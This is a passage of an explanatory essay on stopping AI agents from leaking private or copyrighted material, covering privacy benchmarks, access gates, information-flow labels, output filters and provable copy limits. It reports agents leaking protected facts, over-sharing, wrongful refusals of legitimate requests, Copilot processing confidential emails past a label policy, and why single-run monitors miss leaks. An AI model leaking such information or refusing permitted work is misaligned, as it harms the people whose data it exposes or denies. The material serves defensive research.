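The model can still misjudge a permission, and the agent can fail to follow the plan. Even so, PrivacyFlow reduced the number of tasks with leaks by 53% to 80%, depending on the model. The share of sequences without a leak rose from 53% to 75% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 15% to 70% for DeepSeek V3.2. Simply telling three of the models to protect privacy changed the share of safe tasks by at most 3.2 percentage points, and the share fell for one of them.

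PrivacyFlow adds only the user's answers to the agent's material, so the gain suggests that many of the original leaks happened because the agent didn't use facts it already had. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, PrivacyFlow prevented 382 leaks and caused 57. Only 26 of the 382 prevented leaks came with a new failure to do the task, so it rarely prevented them just by refusing. The added caution reduced usefulness more for DeepSeek V3.2, whose average usefulness score fell from 0.90 to 0.72.

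But an agent can do well on PrivacyBench without working out the allow-sets. Staab and colleagues made sure every task could be completed without telling a protected fact to anyone outside its allow-set, so an agent that always sends the minimum will avoid most leaks. Revealing more than the task required was also PrivacyFlow's most common weakness. It accounted for half of the 200 failures the team examined, such as giving a full street address when the recipient only needed to confirm a ZIP code. Another 31% came from misjudging sensitivity or permission. In one case, the agent took a customs broker's general request for technical specifications as authority to send a secret formula.

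A smaller group of failures resembles the problem of the coded comments at Deloitte. In one, an agent described someone's situation as "medical hardship" to a hospital collecting a debt. The phrase sounds vague, but the hospital could look up the clinical records. What the phrase revealed depended on the information the recipient already had.

If the user's files contain no record of a promise, the agent can still ask her, and she may be the only person who knows. With PrivacyFlow, GPT-5.4 asked the user in 89% of tasks. When Staab and colleagues counted user-approved actions as safe, the share of GPT-5.4's action sequences that were both free of leaks and reasonably useful rose from 70% to 98%. Gemini 3.8 Flash asked in only 3% of tasks, and its share rose little. The 98% is probably too high, because another model played the user and accepted most plans. A real user who was asked about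 nine tasks in ten might soon stop reading the questions.

### Whose norms the benchmarks apply

These scores may measure only agreement with the benchmarks' makers, or with the models that helped them, because no court or employer ruled on the cases. In CIMemories, GPT-5 decided which details were inappropriate and was also one of the models tested. Gemini models wrote much of PrivacyBench and judged the results, including those of other Gemini models. Staab and colleagues checked outputs by hand but acknowledge that biases may remain.

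Mireshghallah and colleagues tried to tie their labels to public opinion using surveys by the privacy researcher Alan Westin, who divided people into privacy "fundamentalists", "pragmatists" and the "unconcerned". They had GPT-5 judge every detail ten times in each role and kept a label only if all the judgements agreed. Guo and colleagues used the same roles for AgentCIScope, and also had a model check each contract against the text of a privacy law or policy.

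This is a reasonable answer for the extreme cases. If even someone unconcerned about privacy would keep a divorce case number from the benefits office, few people would defend sending it. But Westin's respondents never considered these messages, and a model guessed what people like them would think. Requiring unanimity also removes the cases on which people differ. In CIMemories, about 56 of the 147 details in a typical task, or 38%, have no label and don't affect the score. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that much of the released data has blank labels and that this makes the results hard to reproduce. Some of those labels may have been left blank deliberately because of the unanimity rule.

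Direct checks with people are better evidence. Fu and colleagues asked three office workers to judge 200 items from CI-Work without seeing the labels. The workers agreed with the labels on 82.5% to 95% of the items, and with one another on 81% to 88.5%, so the labels matched their views about as well as they matched each other's. That supports comparisons between models, but a single verdict could easily be wrong for a particular office. The automatic judge that looked for leaks also made errors, mostly by missing leaks, so the true leak rates may be somewhat higher than CI-Work reports.

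In AgentCIScope, human reviewers accepted 94.3% of 157 protected labels and 99.4% of 180 public ones. Some of their doubts concerned personal preferences, which a hotel might need to look after a guest. Agents leaked preferences more than any other type of detail, and disputed labels may explain part of that leakage. They probably don't explain most of the gap in leakage between preferences and card numbers, unless the disputes were heavily concentrated in preferences.

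Larger surveys would improve the labels, but they could only show what people usually expect. Fu and colleagues caution that privacy norms differ between organisations, jurisdictions and cultures. An agent that matched the average view perfectly would still tell the personnel office about Priya's operation, even if Tom had promised to wait. A company can supply its own rules by labelling its files and controlling what an agent may retrieve, but the agent will know about a promise made in conversation only if somebody records it.

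## Enforcing the rule outside the model

Once somebody has recorded who may see a file, software can apply the rule without relying on the model's judgement. It can check permissions before the model reads anything, track what the model has read and restrict where the results go, or compare the model's output with an index of known text. All three methods leave the decision to a program that has all or part of the provenance information.

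### Checking access before the model reads

A model can't quote from a document it never received. Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Conductor*, used this principle to design a gate between an assistant and an organisation's documents. Suppose a nurse asks a clinic's assistant about a patient's medication. The request goes through five steps:

1. The assistant sends a query.
2. A search component finds documents that may be relevant and passes on only their identifiers.
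3. The gate compares each document's label with the nurse's role and the list of patients assigned to her.
4. The system fetches the documents that the gate approved.
5. The assistant receives those documents and writes its answer.

The gate approves a medical record for a nurse only if the record's access list includes nurses, she is acting in her medical role, and the patient is one of hers. It refuses by default. It never reads the record or the wording of her request, so rephrasing the request can't change the decision.

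Thornton and colleagues tested the gate on 105 invented documents and 24 invented people, which gave 2,520 pairs of person and document. The gate approved 259 pairs and refused 2,261, exactly as the written policy required. This result shows only that the team programmed the gate correctly. In a second, more informative experiment, the team had models write the labels and passed these to the same gate. The table gives the results for four of the seven set-ups.

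| Model that wrote the labels | Correct sensitivity level | Correct access list | Wrongly released (of 2,261) | Wrongly refused (of 259) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78% | 55% | 40 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 52% | 64 | 34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 23% | 9 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83% | 80% | 11 | 26 |

GPT-5.4 judged document sensitivity best, but its access lists made the gate refuse 39% of the legitimate requests. A document's type usually determines its sensitivity, but the clinic decides who may read it, and that decision might not appear in the text.

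Some of the mismatches may be reasonable disagreements, because a single annotator wrote the policy used as the answer key. But the models were also inconsistent. When the team had each model label the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 decisions changed. Taking a majority vote over the five rounds didn't reliably help. With Sonnet 5, the vote released 66 forbidden pairs, more than any single round. Thornton and colleagues recommend that models draft the descriptive labels and that an accountable person approve the access lists, but they haven't yet tested this arrangement.

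The gate also has limits when the labels are right. It treats each document as a unit, so a record that combines a diagnosis with a billing code is either available in full or not at all. It controls what reaches the assistant but not what the assistant writes, so it cannot stop the assistant from reproducing a poem that the model memorised in training.

Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files, retrieves only material that the user has permission to view. But John (2026) explains in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that company access lists often let employees view far more than anyone intended. Common causes are sites shared with the whole company, public links and group permissions that nobody has reviewed for years. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells security software for AI agents, told John that companies had relied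 on the effort of searching to deter curious staff, but that "agents don't get frustrated or tired". An assistant can quickly find a file that would have taken an employee hours to find, so a permission that was once harmless can now expose the file.

### A fault in Microsoft Copilot

Companies can add a second check based on labels. With Microsoft's software, an administrator can set a policy that stops Copilot from processing any email or document marked "Confidential", even if the user is allowed to open it. This check failed in early 2026. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). In an advisory on 3 February, Microsoft attributed it to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Microsoft was rolling out a fix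 by 10 February. John confirms that Microsoft acknowledged the error and said it had dealt with it.

TahawulTech's *Error sees Microsoft Copilot gain access to confidential emails* reports that Microsoft also said the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. This is plausible, because the emails were in the users' own folders. The harm was therefore smaller than if Copilot had shown one employee's messages to another. But Copilot still processed emails that the companies had decided it shouldn't process at all.

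The labels were correct, but ordinary software, not a model, failed to apply the policy in two folders. A deterministic program can make the same mistake every time, so its developer has to test it everywhere labelled data may be stored. Office365ITPros remarked that Sent Items seemed an easy place to test, since confidential messages routinely end up there.

### Labels that follow the data

An access check on the user isn't enough when an assistant reads files for one person and writes to another. A sales manager and the assistant working for her are both allowed to see next quarter's forecast, but the assistant shouldn't pass it on to a client. *Information-flow control* covers this case by labeling every piece of data. When a program combines two pieces, the result gets the stricter of their labels. Computer scientists call this a *join* and write it ⊔. With two levels, public ⊔ public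 = public, and public ⊔ confidential = confidential.

Suppose the manager's assistant has access to both a public brochure that lists a pump at $400 and a confidential forecast that pump sales will fall. A client asks for the price.

| What the assistant does | Material it has read | Label of anything it writes | Can it write to the client? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the brochure and drafts "The pump costs $400" | Brochure | Public | Yes |
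| Reads the forecast to answer a question from the manager | Brochure and forecast | Confidential | No |
| Drafts "The pump costs $400" again | Brochure and forecast | Confidential | No |

The two drafts are identical, and both are harmless. The software blocks the second because it can't tell which document the model drew on, so it assumes everything the model has read may have influenced every word. If the assistant saves the second draft in its notes, the software labels the notes confidential, along with any message the assistant writes after reading them. This spread of labels, called *label creep*, makes wrongful refusals more common the longer an assistant works.

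Labels that name the permitted readers spread in the same way. If Ana and Ben may read one file, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both. If the summary also covers a third file that only Ana and Carla may read, nobody may read it.

Copilot follows a version of the strictest-label rule. According to Microsoft's documentation, text that Copilot writes from several labelled files gets the highest-priority label among them. If Copilot can't apply that label, for example because the destination is read-only, it doesn't add the text. *Control 2.2*, a troubleshooting guide for administrators, warns that one "Highly Confidential" document among an agent's sources raises the whole agent's inherited label, and advises removing the document if the agent doesn't need it. Using separate sessions for the client's question and the manager's would likewise have kept the pump's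 price public.

### An exception for harmless messages

Information-flow systems usually also allow *declassification*, a controlled exception that releases data despite its label. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, built such an exception into FlowSeal, a system for personal agents that handle email and shared documents. FlowSeal works as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, the user registers each sensitive record with its owner and the people who may receive it. Software can also copy these details from existing access lists.
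2. When the agent reads something, FlowSeal notes which registered records it contains.
3. If the agent combines several records in a summary, the summary inherits the restrictions of all of them.
4. FlowSeal intercepts every attempt to send or share something. It lets messages to trusted recipients through, blocks messages to blacklisted ones and refers the others to a content checker when protected records may be involved.
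5. The checker, a separate call to a language model, receives only the relevant records and the proposed message. It replies "SAFE" or "BLOCKED".
6. After a block, the agent can rewrite the message or ask the record's owner for permission.

The checker could approve "The pump costs $400" because the sentence reveals nothing from the forecast. This limits label creep but again relies on a model's judgement. Shim and colleagues prove that, if labels are correct and every message passes through the interceptor, no message derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checker wrongly approves it. The checker sometimes misses a paraphrase, and sometimes blocks a message that names a protected record without revealing its contents.

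The team measured usefulness on 105 tasks that needed no protected information, such as giving general advice. Agents with FlowSeal completed 72.4% of them, while agents with five defences that relied on prompts or on a model's judgement of the output completed between 25.1% and 75.9%. When the team replaced FlowSeal's checker with a rule that blocked everything it would have reviewed, completion fell to zero. The test was harsh, since FlowSeal recognised none of the recipients and the owners ignored every request for permission, but it shows how much work strict labels can stop. Approving everything instead raised completion to 79.4%, but 24.9% of protected items leaked in a separate disclosure test, compared with 0.5% with the checker.

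None of the tasks behind the 72.4% figure required the agent to share anything sensitive, so the figure does not reflect an important drawback of FlowSeal. In another test, a recipient had a legitimate need for protected records and the owner would consent if asked. FlowSeal's agents shared only 32.7% of the records they should have passed on, because they asked for consent less often. Agents with four of the other defences shared between 61.0% and 85.6%.

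FlowSeal also raised the cost of a run from $0.092 to $0.109 and made it 37% slower, mainly because agents had to rewrite blocked messages. A company could easily accept the added expense and delay for medical records, but the wrongful refusals would probably bother its staff more.

### Matching output against an index

Access lists and file labels do not stop a model from reproducing text it memorised in training, but a developer can compare the model's output with an index of known text. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduced *MemFree decoding*, which makes this comparison as the model generates text. Before the model adds a *token* (a word or part of a word), MemFree checks whether the latest run of, say, ten tokens would then match a run in the training data. If it would, MemFree rules out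 that token and the model selects another.

Searching hundreds of gigabytes of text for every token would be too slow, so MemFree uses a *Bloom filter*, a compact data structure that never misses a stored sequence but occasionally flags one that was not stored. Ippolito and colleagues needed only 1.6 gigabytes for an 800-gigabyte training set. They saved space by leaving out sequences that occurred only once, because models are most likely to memorise repeated text. A passage memorised from a single copy could therefore get past the filter.

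As with a limit on quotations, the filter's errors depend on the length of the sequence it matches. A filter that blocks any four-word match would stop a model from writing "at the end of", while one that requires a 50-word match would let through all of Pound's two-line poem.

Exact matching also misses close copies. When MemFree blocked the exact continuation, models sometimes changed a space or a punctuation mark, or wrote "&" for "and", and continued the memorised passage, although nobody had told them to make such changes. In a separate measurement without the filter, counting close copies as well as exact ones as much as doubled the number of memorised passages. The increase depends on how close a copy must be to count, and Ippolito and colleagues caution that a person might not regard every match under their measure as a copy. A looser filter would catch more paraphrases but would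 also block more text that only resembles the original.

MemFree's index contains training text regardless of its legal status. Ippolito and colleagues didn't distinguish between a model that reveals private information and one that correctly quotes a president's speech. To enforce a copyright rule, a developer would need an up-to-date index of the works protected in each country, which would supply the provenance fact that the output lacks.

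GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant separate from Microsoft's office assistant, has a similar filter. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes an option to block any suggestion of 150 or more characters that matches public code, ignoring spaces and line breaks. GitHub acknowledged that blocking didn't suit every use and announced that it would also show programmers where matching code appeared and under what licence. A programmer who can comply with the licence may then keep the code.

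GitHub now compares each suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters in total, with an index of all public repositories on its site. The index omits private repositories and code hosted elsewhere, and GitHub refreshes it only every few months. In the editor, GitHub gives references only for suggestions that the programmer accepts, and it doesn't check those she has altered. The search typically finds matches for less than 1% of suggestions, but that figure doesn't include copied code that the search misses.

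A match may also be a coincidence. GitHub suggests that programmers test the feature by asking Copilot for "FizzBuzz", a beginners' exercise that replaces multiples of three with "Fizz" and multiples of five with "Buzz". Copilot typically writes a common solution that matches public code. One sample log lists two matches, one under the GPL-3.0 licence and one with no licence GitHub could identify. Thousands of students could have written the same few lines independently, so the match is hardly evidence that Copilot copied either project. Blocking the code because one copy is under the GPL would probably be a wrongful refusal.

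### What a single answer can't establish

An output filter works well for a rule against reproducing particular words. Many confidentiality rules also forbid paraphrasing the secret, and to enforce them the filter would need to establish whether the secret influenced the answer. In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave a precise condition for the absence of such influence. Under their condition, *noninterference*, nothing one group of users does can affect what another group sees. SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, says the theory has provided a formal basis for military security policies.

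Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, restate the condition as a comparison. If someone deleted every command from users with a high clearance, users with a low clearance should still see the same outputs. For an assistant that doesn't answer at random, the equivalent requirement is

reply(q, s) = reply(q, s′)

for every question q from the client and every two possible versions, s and s′, of the secret. The client should get the same reply whether the forecast predicts a rise or a fall in sales.

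This condition is about at least two runs, so a monitor that watches only one can't check it. Suppose the secret is 1 if the forecast predicts a fall and 0 otherwise, and two assistants each send the client a single digit. One picks the digit by tossing a coin, and the other sends the secret.

| Secret | Digit sent | Coin-tossing assistant | Leaking assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Possible | Possible |
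| 0 | 1 | Possible | Impossible |
| 1 | 0 | Possible | Impossible |
| 1 | 1 | Possible | Possible |

The coin-tossing assistant reveals nothing, so a monitor that checks runs one at a time should accept all four of its possible runs. But then it must also accept both runs of the leaking assistant, because they are among the same four. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, used this form of argument to prove that a class of confidentiality requirements are not properties of individual runs. They are properties of the set of runs a system can produce. Clarkson and Schneider named such properties *hyperproperties*. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys the methods since developed to specify and monitor them, but the analysis still has to relate several runs to one another.

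Language models complicate this because they choose their words partly at random. An assistant that sends the true digit 99% of the time and the wrong one otherwise can produce all four runs, yet it reveals almost everything about the secret. To reveal nothing, an assistant would have to send each digit with the same probability whatever the secret is. In terms of the earlier error bound, the total variation distance between its replies under the two secrets would have to be zero.

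An output filter normally sees one answer at a time. If the client asks whether to buy a pump now and the assistant replies "I'd wait until next quarter", the reply matches nothing in the forecast. The filter can't tell from the sentence whether this is general advice or whether the assistant expects a price cut because the forecast is poor.

Even a refusal can reveal information. When Office365ITPros tested the repaired Copilot with a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny", Copilot replied that it had found a reference to the project but couldn't disclose the content. This was harmless because the tester had written the email, but the same reply to someone without access would have confirmed that the project existed. Thornton and colleagues' gate can avoid this by withholding a document without revealing its existence to the assistant.

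Some stricter rules can be checked in a single run. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a ban on writing to the network after reading a file. One log can show that a program has broken this ban. Similarly, if software withholds the forecast from the assistant, or blocks every message to the client once the assistant has read it, the contents of the forecast can't influence what the client receives, unless they reach the assistant or the client by another route. However, blocking every message also blocks the price of the pump. FlowSeal's checker can let the price through, but because it judges only a single message, it could also approve the advice to wait.

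## Training methods that limit copying in advance

A developer can leave fewer hard cases for filters and checkers to handle as answers appear by dealing with provenance before release. The simplest way is to train a model only on text that anyone may copy, so that it has little protected text to repeat. A developer can also train on protected works but limit how much any one of them affects the model's answers. For some methods of this kind, researchers have proved upper bounds on the chance of copying.

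### Models trained on open text

For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including old books, government documents, research papers and open-source code. They accepted public-domain works and works under licences that let anyone use, change and share them for any purpose. This ruled out Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use or adaptations.

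They used a filtered version of the collection to train Comma, a model with 7 billion weights. After a trillion tokens of training, Comma beat models of the same size and training budget, such as Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the benchmarks. It did especially well on programming and academic knowledge but worse on some tests of common sense, perhaps because few hobby sites and personal blogs have open licences. Qwen3 8B, a similar-sized model trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests. Comma could not easily match it by training for longer, because open text is scarce. To reach two trillion tokens, the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times.

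A newer model gives a more direct measure of what modern text contributes. In April 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. They also trained a twin on modern web pages, using the same design and amount of computation. *Introducing talkie* reports that talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic. The team suspects that poorly scanned pages and a different mix of subjects explain much of the remaining difference.

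As Willison (2026) points out, talkie's base model was trained only on text that is out of copyright in the United States. Some of that text may still be under copyright elsewhere, as Christie's 1930 novel is in the United Kingdom.

Developers also disagree about which licences count as open. Kandpal and colleagues accepted *share-alike* licences, which require anyone who adapts a work to release the result on the same terms. So did Gienapp (2025) in *The German Commons*, a collection of 155 billion tokens of German. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), a Dutch collection, excludes share-alike texts. Its reasoning is that if a model counts as an adaptation of its training text, a company that trained a model on such texts would have to release the model on the same terms.

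The law is unsettled, and caution can rule out much of the training data. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes a project that fine-tuned a model on 2,657 scientific articles, of which only 1,431 (54%) had suitable licences. When parts of an article's licence statement disagreed, the developer followed the most restrictive part. The developer released a model fine-tuned on the suitable articles and kept the model fine-tuned on all 2,657 private.

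### Protected text in open collections

A list of open sources can still let in protected text. Someone who doesn't own the copyright to a novel may post it online under a Creative Commons licence, and a program that reads licence tags will collect it as open text. Kandpal and colleagues call this "license laundering". To avoid it, they rejected several popular datasets and chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand. They also searched the web for pages with Creative Commons markers, but on some pages the licence covered only a photograph, so they checked the 1,000 largest sites themselves and kept only those where everything had an open licence.

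A licence granted in good faith can also cover a document that contains someone else's words. An American government report is in the public domain, but it may quote several pages of a copyrighted novel. Removing duplicates would probably not catch the quoted pages. Kandpal and colleagues treated two documents as duplicates only if they shared more than 90% of their 20-word sequences, so a long report and a book review that quote the same two pages would both stay in the training data.

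Audits of historical collections give some idea of how many errors remain. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918. Known later text makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the collection. The higher figure would be roughly 12 million words, or more than 100 novels. The collection also includes 79 translations that are openly licensed but not in the public domain. The team relied on catalogue dates and did not check when each author died, although European copyright terms usually depend on the author's date of death.

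*Lüshi-1840* (2026) tried to exclude everything written after 1840 from the training data for a model of classical Chinese. It reviewed the dates of 14,934 books and kept 8,359. An inspection of some of the kept books found at least four that appeared to be later works, including one that mentions the Taiping war. It also found a medical classic that still contained 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. The classic's date was correct but did not apply to the notes, which could have their own copyright.

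Stray passages like these can affect what a model learns. In *Talkie*, the blogger abvx reports that talkie's developers built a classifier to remove modern introductions and footnotes, but that the model still seemed to have learned some details of the Second World War.

Licence tags on published datasets are little help in finding such errors. Jewitt (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined 3,338 datasets and 6,664 models and found that about 96% of each lacked the licence text that their licences require. Missing licence text doesn't show that a dataset contains protected work, but it leaves a developer with only a tag, which anyone could have chosen from a menu.

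### Near access-freeness

A developer who wants a model to learn from modern books needs some other way to prevent copying. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed comparing the model with one that never saw the work in question. For each protected work C, let safe_C be a model trained without access to C. The released model p is *k-near access-free* if, for every prompt x, every answer y and every protected work C,

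p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe_C(y | x)

Adding up over all answers that closely resemble C gives the useful result:

chance that p copies C ≤ 2ᵏ × chance that safe_C copies C

The safe model can normally reproduce the work C only by coincidence, which copyright law permits as independent creation. Suppose the chance of this is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, and k is 10. The released model may then be up to 1,024 times as likely to reproduce C, so its chance of doing so is at most 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion.

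The bound is useful only when the safe model is very unlikely to produce the same text by coincidence. If a user pastes in a poem and asks the model to repeat it, even the safe model will probably comply, so the bound allows the released model to do the same. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable, since nobody would blame a word processor for what a user pastes into it.

They also showed how to build such a model. The developer splits the training data in two so that each protected work is in only one half, and trains a model on each half. A combined model then gives every possible answer the smaller of the two models' probabilities, rescaled so that the total is 100%. In their example, each model has memorised one work and recites it half the time:

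| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Smaller probability | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work A | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Work B | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Other text | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The combined model never reproduces either work. In general, k is at most log₂(1/(1 − TV)), where TV is the total variation distance between the two models' answers to the prompt. Here that distance is 50%, so k is at most 1. Even at a distance of 99%, k would be at most 6.7.

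A developer could use this method without knowing which works are in copyright, by treating every text as if it were protected. But the method's effect depends on how often and where a text occurs, whatever its legal status. It would also suppress a public-domain poem that appeared in only one half of the data. If a protected novel appeared in both halves, both models could learn it and the combined model could still recite it. Vyas and colleagues suggest grouping works by content or author so that related texts end up in the same half.

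### How a model that meets the condition can still copy

Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proved that near access-freeness does not rule out word-for-word copying. One proof uses the splitting method with a training procedure that stores stories by plot. When a user describes a plot, the resulting model reproduces the story stored under that plot word for word, or generates a new one if none is stored. The request contains nothing protected, because copyright doesn't cover ideas.

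Suppose a novel with that plot is in the first half of the data. The first model outputs the novel with 100% probability. The second could produce many different texts, so it has a minuscule chance of producing the novel by accident. The first model gives every other text a probability of zero, so the smaller of the two probabilities is zero for all of them. Only the novel remains, and rescaling raises its probability to 100%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the two models' answers have almost nothing in common, which makes k enormous for this prompt and the bound useless.

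Requiring a small k for every prompt doesn't solve the problem either, because a user can ask more than once. For example, a safe model might answer every question with a random 0 or 1, while the released model answers question number n with the nth bit of a protected poem. The released model gives the correct bit a probability of 1 and the safe model gives it 1/2, so k is only 1. A 500-character poem is about 4,000 bits, so a user can get all of it by asking about 4,000 questions. Cohen shows that this also works when k is below 1. The released model is then only somewhat more likely to give the correct bit than the wrong one, but the user can ask each question many times and take the majority answer.

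These training procedures are artificial, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may give useful protection in many natural settings. But some experimental evidence counts against it. Cohen describes an attack by Xiang Li, Qianli Shen and Kenji Kawaguchi on image generators that used a version of the method. When the attackers entered the caption of an image from the training data, 0.40% of single attempts gave an infringing copy. Trying repeatedly and keeping the closest result raised the rate to 13.64%. With prompts written by an algorithm, the rates were 8.52% for single attempts and 77.36% for repeated ones. The attackers' version of the method differed from the original, so Cohen calls the results strong evidence but not conclusive.

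### Clean-room protection

Cohen's alternative covers everything a user does with the model, not just one prompt. It uses the idea of a clean room, which had come up in the dispute over chardet. Suppose Alice owns a copy of *Green Eggs and Ham* and is writing her own children's book with a model's help. In the real world, the model's training data included *Green Eggs and Ham*. In an imaginary clean room, the developer removed the book from the data, along with every parody, translation or other text derived from it, and then retrained the model. Alice behaves the same way in both worlds.

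The definition has two parameters:

- *β* limits the chance of copying in the clean room. A user is β-blameless if, whichever protected work the developer removes, she has at most a β chance of producing something substantially similar to it or to any other protected work missing from the data.
- *κ* limits the chance of copying in the real world. A training procedure is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has at most a κ chance of producing something substantially similar to any protected work.

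If Alice typed out *Green Eggs and Ham* and asked the model to repeat it, she would copy the book even in the clean room, so she wouldn't be blameless and the guarantee wouldn't cover her. The user who asked 4,000 questions about bits is blameless, because she would get only random bits in the clean room, yet the real model gives her the poem. A procedure that produces such a model therefore fails Cohen's test, although the model is near access-free with k = 1.

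### What differential privacy adds

Cohen also proved that an existing method, *differential privacy*, can meet the new definition. A training procedure is differentially private if adding or removing any one item of training data makes little difference to the model it produces. More exactly, if the procedure produces a certain kind of model with probability P without the item, it does so with probability at most e^ε × P + δ when the item is included. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stricter limits. Developers usually achieve differential privacy by adding random noise during training.

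The theorem applies to datasets that Cohen calls "golden", in which at most one item stems from any one protected work. Such a dataset could include the cover of the Beatles' *Abbey Road* or a parody of it, but not both. It could include any number of parodies of the *Mona Lisa*, which is out of copyright.

The proof is short. In a golden dataset, removing a protected work and everything that stems from it means removing at most one item. Differential privacy then limits the real chance of copying that work to e^ε times the clean-room chance, plus δ. A blameless user's clean-room chance is at most β. Adding up over all N protected works represented in the dataset, and including another β for works that aren't, gives

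κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

For example, if ε is 5, N is 200,000 and δ is zero, the formula multiplies β by about 30 million. Someone writing a wedding toast might accept a 10% risk of copying, which requires a β of about 3 in a billion. A bestselling novelist who wants a risk of one in a billion needs a β of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. (Cohen uses the same examples but gives less demanding values, which don't follow from the formula.) Cohen guesses that a conscientious person can achieve a β of one in a million or perhaps one in a billion, so the guarantee might be enough for the toast but not for the novel.

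With 20,000 protected works and a β of one in a billion, the risk falls to 0.3%. The true risk is probably lower, because the formula assumes that a user could accidentally copy any work in the dataset, but as Cohen notes, a realistic picture of a bird will never look like the Cat in the Hat.

A golden dataset usually stays golden over time, because an expired copyright leaves one fewer work to consider, and an item already in the dataset can't stem from a work created later. An exception would be a law that restores copyright in old works, as an American statute did in the 1990s.

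### Combining a safe model with a stronger one

Differential privacy has to be part of training, so it can't help a developer who already has a capable model. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, introduced a method that works on finished models. It pairs a strong model, which may have memorised protected books, with a small "safe" model trained only on open text. It works as follows:

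1. Before the answer starts, the system checks how much more predictable the prompt is to the strong model than to the safe one. A large difference suggests that the strong model has memorised the source, so the system begins with a debt that keeps the first words close to the safe model's.
2. For each new token, both models give a probability to every possible choice.
3. The system blends the two sets of probabilities, staying as close to the strong model as a fixed budget allows. The budget limits how far the blend may depart from the safe model.
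4. Any budget that the system doesn't use is available for later tokens.

The opening debt exists because copying tends to start early. Given the first line of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, the strong model continued with Tolkien's text, while the blend produced a plausible new continuation.

He and colleagues tested the method on excerpts from 16 novels under US copyright. They measured overlap in six ways and calculated how much of the gap between the strong model and the safe one each method closed. The table gives the best results among settings that closed at least 75% of the gap, with Llama 3.1 70B as the strong model and the team's TinyComma 1.8B as the safe one. Factuality is the share of claims in generated biographies that web search results supported. Another model graded fluency from 1 to 5.

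| Method | Factuality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 0.09 | 3.0 |
| CP-Fuse | 0.20 | 3.21 |
| MemFree | 0.37 | 3.18 |
| TokenSwap | 0.44 | 3.77 |
| Anchored Decoding | 0.53 | 4.02 |

Like Anchored Decoding, CP-Fuse and TokenSwap combine two models, while MemFree filters out exact matches. Instructing the strong model not to output copyrighted material never closed 75% of the gap. Anchored Decoding made Llama only about 1.1 times slower, because the safe model is much smaller. Anchored Decoding kept its advantage across all six pairs of models tested. These were base models, without the further training that turns a model into an assistant, so the results may not fully carry over to the assistants people use.

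The formal guarantee is weaker than the experimental results might suggest. Anchored Decoding satisfies a version of near access-freeness that limits the *average* departure from the safe model rather than the departure on each answer. In the earlier example, with k = 10 and a baseline of 2⁻⁴⁰, the strict condition allowed copying about once in a billion answers. If the 10-bit limit applies only to the average, a model can copy the work in up to 27% of its answers, because the answers that stay close to the safe model offset the others. He and colleagues also built a version with the strict guarantee, which had a better trade-off on fluency but a worse one on factuality. For the main version, the measured reduction in copying is better evidence than the theorem.

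Anchored Decoding also depends on the safe model's training data. TinyComma was trained on the Common Pile, so both models may have memorized a passage that entered that collection under a false licence. The blend could then reproduce the passage without using much of its budget.

### Objections to provable protection

Legal scholars and computer scientists have questioned whether a mathematical condition can stand in for copyright law. In "Can Copyright Be Reduced to Privacy?", to which Cohen responds, Niva Elkin-Koren and three colleagues objected that such conditions are too strict because they also restrict lawful uses, such as fair use and quoting from public-domain works. They also objected that the conditions are too lenient when the same protected expression appears in many training texts, because removing one text then makes little difference to what the model learns.

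Cohen agrees with both points but denies that anyone proposed to replace copyright law with a formula. The aim is a condition sufficient to prevent infringement. Such a condition can be useful even if it forbids some lawful copying, but it fails if it allows infringement. This is a fair answer if the only goal is to avoid infringement, but the strictness causes wrongful refusals for users. For example, a model can't recite a poem by Blake if a limit on copying applies to every text. The developer could exempt works in the public domain, but would have to determine which works qualify.

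Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann made a more specific objection, which Cohen calls the sharpest. Near access-freeness is named after the legal requirement that someone accused of copying must have had access to the original. Vyas and colleagues hoped to show that a model's output was close to what a model without access would have produced. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann replied that, under the law, a defendant who copied a work from the plaintiff can't escape liability by showing that she would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else.

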